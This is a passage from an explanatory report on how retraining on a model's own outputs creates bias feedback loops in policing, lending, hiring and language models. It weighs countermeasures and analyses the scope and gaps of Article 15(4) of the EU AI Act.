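In the seeded version, the gap widened in the first round while the exam score hardly moved, which supports the paper's main claim that bias can grow before a developer sees the model getting worse. In the few-shot version, the gap grew for two rounds and then shrank almost to where it began, probably because the model had deteriorated rather than recovered. By the fifth round its exam score was no better than guessing, and a model that processes text less accurately is less able to treat men and women differently.

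The other evidence is mixed. In the seeded version, the score on a separate test of social bias doubled from 0.51 to 1.02, but on a third test the model's preference for stereotyped sentences rose and fell with no clear trend. The first round of training on human biographies had also raised the gender gap, from 10.3 to 13.2, about as much as the first synthetic round did.

The gap grew even though every seeded biography began with human words. This result fits poorly with the idealised formula for retraining on mixed data, whose assumption of perfect copying evidently failed here. Proskurina and colleagues also found growing bias when they kept generating new text but started each round of training from an earlier model, so resetting the model does not solve the problem if biased later models still generate the training data. The experiment demonstrates a loop in a real model, but the model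 was small, was used only in the laboratory, and had far less fresh human text than a commercial developer would use.

The evidence is less direct for lending and hiring. Komiyama and Noda's result on hiring is a theorem about an idealised market. LendingClub's records show how many outcomes a lender never sees, but not what happens when a lender retrains its model on the rest. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights expects its policing results to have wider implications because employers and lenders use the same kinds of model, but it did not simulate hiring or lending.

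### What the countermeasures cost

The Agency also tested ways to weaken the loop in its policing simulations. Correcting the historical records alone did not seem very effective. Regularisation, a mathematical penalty that keeps predictions from becoming too extreme, had some success. It takes almost no extra computation, but a strong penalty also makes the forecasts understate real differences between areas, and at some point they stop being useful.

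Random checks address selective observation directly. A police force could reserve some patrols for randomly chosen areas, just as Kilbertus and colleagues would have a lender accept some applicants whom its model rejects. None of the policing simulations above tried this, but Bogotá's map allows a rough estimate of how many patrols it would take. Fifty squares were 5.7% of the city's area, so there were about 880 in all. If police reserved five of 50 daily patrols for random squares, each square would get about two random visits a year. That is far too few to measure crime in a single square, but each of the 19 districts would get about 96 visits a year on average, which might expose a large error at the district level. The random patrols would take up a tenth of all patrols, and most of them would go to places where police expect little crime.

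Independent data avoid that sacrifice, because a survey can measure crime without sending officers anywhere. Akpinar and colleagues divided the model's forecasts by each district's reporting rate from the survey. This brought the number of hot spots in most districts close to the right figure, but the model often placed them in the wrong squares within a district, because every square in it received the same correction. A survey that covered each of the 880 squares as thoroughly as the original covered each district would need about 460,000 participants instead of 10,000. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) describes a cheaper first step, a method that uses police records alone to find areas whose reporting pattern differs from that of similar areas. This could help a city decide where to survey, but it does not estimate how much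 crime is missing from the records.

A comparison group works well where a prediction leads to an action that changes the outcome, as with the hospital that gives extra care to patients at high risk of readmission. Suppose 30% of these patients would return without the extra care and 15% with it. A model retrained on treated patients will estimate their risk at 15%, and the hospital may then withdraw care from people who still need it. If the hospital instead gives 100 randomly chosen high-risk patients ordinary care, about 30 will return, and the model can learn the risk without extra care. An ethics committee may refuse to allow this, however, because the extra care would have prevented about 15 of those readmissions.

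In policing, the comparison group would have to consist of districts that never use the software and whose records stay out of its training data. Alternating days, as in the Los Angeles trial, is not enough. If the forecasts do prevent crime, those districts lose the benefit for as long as the comparison lasts. The Los Angeles trial leaves the size of that loss uncertain. Crime fell by 7.4% with the software's maps and by 3.5% with the analysts' maps, but the estimates were too imprecise to establish that the software did better.

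Pausing updates is the easiest measure to carry out, but it preserves any existing bias and lets the model go out of date. None of these studies tested a pause. The nearest evidence is the one-year map in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, which still updated daily but changed slowly because each day added little to a long history. Its patrols became less evenly spread across neighbourhoods in only three of eight settings, but in six of the eight it had the largest average gap between Black and white neighbourhoods' shares of patrols.

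## What Article 15(4) requires and which systems it reaches

Article 15(4) of the AI Act lets the provider choose among such countermeasures. The provider is the body that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and releases it under its own name. The duty covers only high-risk AI systems, which must meet the Act's strict product requirements. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product, such as a medical device, regulated under the laws in Annex I, or because Annex III lists its intended use, such as recruitment or credit scoring.

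### Preventing loops and dealing with the rest

The third subparagraph of Article 15(4), given in full in the European Commission's *Article 15*, covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that "continue to learn" after release. Providers must develop these systems so as to "eliminate or reduce as far as possible" the risk that "possibly biased outputs" will affect later inputs. They must also make sure that any loops that still form are "duly addressed with appropriate mitigation measures".

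A lender could work towards the first duty by approving some applicants at random. For the second, it could have staff review refusals whenever one group's approval rate drops sharply. Both duties concern how the provider develops the system, so the provider has to plan the review before release.

The European Commission's *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2021), the proposal for the Act, contained only the duty to mitigate, in what was then Article 15(3). A provider could have let a loop form and still complied by correcting its effects. The proposal also described loops more narrowly, as "outputs used as an input for future operations", where the final text has outputs "influencing" that input. The difference matters for selective observation because a lender's records contain repayments, not the model's scores. The outputs are not literally used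 as inputs, but they influence the inputs by determining who gets a loan.

### What the words cover

The Act does not define "continue to learn". *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) takes it to mean online learning. On that reading, a model that its provider retrains every few months falls outside the duty. Recital 12, part of the Act's non-binding preamble, gives this reading some support. It links adaptiveness after release to "self-learning capabilities", which suggests a system that changes itself rather than one that engineers retrain.

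Article 15(4) sets no timetable for updates, and a feedback loop can form whether a system updates continuously or in batches. If only continuous updating counted, a provider could escape the duty by saving each day's data and updating overnight. The duty therefore probably covers any system designed to retrain on data from its own use. Until a court rules, a provider that assumes batch updates are exempt is taking a risk.

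The word "possibly" means that providers cannot wait for proof of bias. The bias also does not have to be discriminatory. Article 15(4) has no limit like the one in Article 10(2)(f), the Act's main rule on bias in data sets, which concerns biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to lead to unlawful discrimination. If the lender's groups A and B were customers from two different websites, the stuck estimate for B would still be a biased output. Nolte and colleagues point out that researchers usually study this problem under fairness, although the duty is in an article on robustness. A provider that gives Article 15 to its robustness engineers may therefore find they have no tests for this problem.

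"Input for future operations" is also awkward. The Act defines input data as the data from which a system produces an output, and it defines training data separately. Read strictly, the phrase would cover input data but not training data. That would make little sense in a rule limited to systems that learn, so the phrase presumably covers both.

"As far as possible" in Article 15(4) cannot be literal, because a provider can always eliminate the loop by switching off the learning, and the Act clearly permits systems that learn. The Act must therefore allow some balancing. Nolte and colleagues conclude that the required level of robustness depends on the system's purpose and the state of the art, and that the Act accepts some residual risk. The standard still looks demanding. Deman notes that the general risk-management rule in Article 9(5) changed during drafting from "as far as possible",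 the phrase used in Article 15(4), to "as far as technically feasible", which Deman considers less strict.

It remains unclear whether cost is a defence. The discarding repair for the policing urn costs little, so a provider would struggle to justify omitting it where it works. A lender that would have to make thousands of loans at an expected loss has a better argument.

### How the duty fits with the rest of the Act

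Article 16 makes the provider responsible for compliance. A bank that builds a scoring model for its own use is a provider, while an organisation that uses someone else's system is a "deployer" and has lighter duties, such as following the instructions and monitoring how the system operates. This division is poorly suited to feedback loops because deployers take the actions that shape the data. For example, a software company that designs a CV screener to show recruiters some low-ranked candidates cannot make the recruiters read those CVs.

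Article 10(2)(f) requires providers to examine training, validation and test data for bias, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". The 2021 proposal did not mention these loops. Article 10(2)(g) requires providers to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate the biases they find. These rules apply both to the data used to develop a system's first release and to the data its use later produces.

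Before release, a provider must also complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most Annex III uses, the provider does this check itself. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but Article 43(4) exempts changes to a learning system that the provider planned and documented at the initial assessment. For example, a lender could document that it will refit its model every quarter and that each group's approval rate will stay within stated limits. If a loop pushed group B's rate below its limit, the lender could no longer rely on the exemption. However, the lender chooses the limits, and approval rates would rarely fall outside wide ones.

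Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. Recital 155 (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) describes this monitoring as key to addressing risks from systems that continue to learn. But monitoring that covers only approved applicants will miss selective observation, as the lender's accuracy checks did in the loan example.

### Four systems

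A credit scorer retrained every quarter is high-risk because Annex III covers systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of individuals. Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems, but Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* notes that the exemption excludes systems that profile people, as credit scorers do. Whether Article 15(4) covers the scorer's feedback loop depends on the meaning of "continue to learn". If quarterly retraining does not count, the lender avoids only the stricter duty to prevent the loop as far as possible. Article 10 still requires the lender to examine each new training set for bias and take "appropriate" measures.

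**A CV screener that learns from recruiters' choices** is the clearest case. Annex III includes systems used to "analyse and filter job applications", and this one learns from its own use. If recruiters read only the top-ranked CVs, selective observation arises here too. *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*, a summary by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, explains that human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk, so leaving the final choice to a person does not change the screener's classification.

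A lender's model may use credit histories that its earlier refusals helped to create. If the model never changes, the third subparagraph of Article 15(4) does not apply. Nolte and colleagues argue that the provider may still have to address the loop under Article 15(1), which requires appropriate and consistent accuracy throughout a system's lifecycle. That argument works only if the loop makes the model less accurate. A refused applicant who then has to borrow elsewhere at a higher rate may become more likely to default. The model's low score would then be accurate, but the loop would still have done harm. Article 9 fits better because it requires providers to manage foreseeable risks to fundamental rights whether or not the system learns.

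The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights pointed out in 2022 that the proposed Act did not cover place-based predictive policing, and the final Act probably does not either. Annex III lists five kinds of law-enforcement system: those that assess a person's risk of becoming a victim, assess a person's risk of offending, serve as polygraphs, evaluate evidence, or profile people during investigations. Software that forecasts burglaries in a square 150 metres wide does none of these things. The entry on offending also mentions the past criminal behaviour of "groups", and a lawyer could argue that the residents of a few streets are a group. That argument looks weak for software like PredPol, which counts incidents without assessing who committed them. It would be stronger for software that also used residents' criminal records.

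The Commission may clarify the point in its guidelines on high-risk classification. It published the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) in May, and *Draft high risk guidelines*, a newsletter from EU AI Regulation Decoded, reported that the final version was due by the end of 2026. But guidelines are not binding and cannot add a use to Annex III. Adding one would take a formal amendment, which Article 7 allows the Commission to make under certain conditions.

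Article 5 separately bans predicting whether a particular person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits, so it does not cover forecasts about places. Place-based predictive policing, the best-known example of a feedback loop, also seems to fall outside Article 15(4), although police forces must still respect fundamental rights and discrimination law. Even if place-based systems became high-risk, providers might struggle to detect a loop, because Recital 155 excludes police forces' sensitive operational data from providers' monitoring, and patrol records could well count as such data.

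### Dates and missing standards

The duty applies from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk under Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to those under Annex I. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, according to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The *Article 15* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu, quoted here, shows the new dates but uses the 2024 text, so providers should check the wording against the amended Act.

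The Omnibus also narrowed the duty's scope. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that it moved machinery to the part of Annex I governed mainly by sector-specific law, so Article 15(4) will not apply directly to AI in machines. The duty may also not cover older systems, because Article 111(2) of the 2024 text generally exempts high-risk systems released before the rules apply, unless their design later changes significantly. Those used by public authorities have a later deadline to comply. It is unclear whether a model's own learning could count as a change of design.

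The delay was partly due to missing harmonised standards. These are European technical standards that, once cited in the EU's Official Journal, give those who follow them a presumption of compliance. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026. The others, including those needed for robustness and bias, were still in development.

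### Is the rule too vague or too narrow?

*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) criticises Article 15 for setting general goals without metrics or acceptable thresholds. A provider cannot work out from Article 15(4) how much of a feedback loop it may leave in place, and a regulator would struggle to prove that the provider left too much.

The best reply is that no single number would work. The lender in the loan example, for instance, would have met an accuracy threshold. A useful test for lending would estimate how refused applicants would have repaid, and one for policing would compare patrols with an independent measure of crime. Tamponi and colleagues agree that the right test depends on the use, the data and the model. They propose general standards, more specific ones for each sector, and a shared collection of tests that can change as methods improve. Schnitzer,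 Auer and colleagues (2026), in *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, describe a similar arrangement as normal in EU product law, where legislation sets the goals and standards supply technical detail that would soon be out of date in a statute.

That is a good case for a flexible rule, but it depends on standards that do not yet exist and may be too general to help once they are finished. Tamponi and colleagues found that the only international robustness standard the EU had adopted gave only an overview of methods for assessing neural networks.

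Meding (2025) points out in *It's complicated* that Article 10 covers bias in data, but Article 15(4) covers bias in outputs only if the system continues to learn. Meding finds no clear reason for treating the outputs of fixed models differently. Standards may not be able to close this gap, because the bodies that write them have to work within the law.

Other duties cover part of this gap. Schnitzer and colleagues list feedback-loop bias as one of 40 sources of AI risk that Articles 9 to 15 address, and they stress that the list is a minimum because Article 9 requires providers to look for every foreseeable risk. Meding notes that ordinary discrimination law still applies to a fixed model's outputs. However, that law usually depends on someone noticing the harm and bringing a case, and a refused applicant sees only their own refusal. The gap is therefore narrower than Article 15(4) alone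 suggests, but a fixed model can cause the same harm as a learning one while its provider has a weaker duty to prevent it.

### What a provider could record now

Providers can start collecting evidence before the standards are ready. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with a bank's software and compliance teams to turn the Act's requirements into 488 questions for providers of recruitment systems. Eight of the questions concern learning after release. They cover which data the system learns from, when its outputs return as inputs, how the provider would detect the resulting bias, and what it would do if a countermeasure failed.

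For the CV screener, the provider could answer them by keeping four kinds of record:

- for each application, the model version, the rank, whether a recruiter read it and what the recruiter decided
- for each update, which of those decisions entered the training data, and each group's shortlisting rate before and after
- the results for a random sample of low-ranked applications that recruiters read without knowing the rank
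- the limits at which the provider will stop the updates or restore an earlier version, with the date it set them.

The random sample is the most informative because it includes applications that recruiters would otherwise not read. Suppose recruiters read five extra applications for each of 100 vacancies, chosen at random from those the screener ranked low. If only 2% of low-ranked applicants deserve an interview, recruiters should pick about ten of the 500. If they pick 50, the screener is missing many good candidates. The sample would not reveal prejudice that the recruiters and the screener share, so the provider would also need evidence from another source, such as a skills test.

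The questions have no pass mark, and some providers won't be able to answer them. Punzi and colleagues designed the toolkit for a screener built on another company's language model. The screener's provider is legally responsible for the whole system, but the other company may not reveal how it trained the model. If that company later retrains it on text that includes the screener's past assessments, a loop could form in a part of the system that the provider cannot inspect. Punzi and colleagues suggest using the written agreements that Article 25(4) requires between such companies to obtain the missing information. The provider can also run the same set of test CVs after every change to the model and keep the results, without the other company's cooperation.
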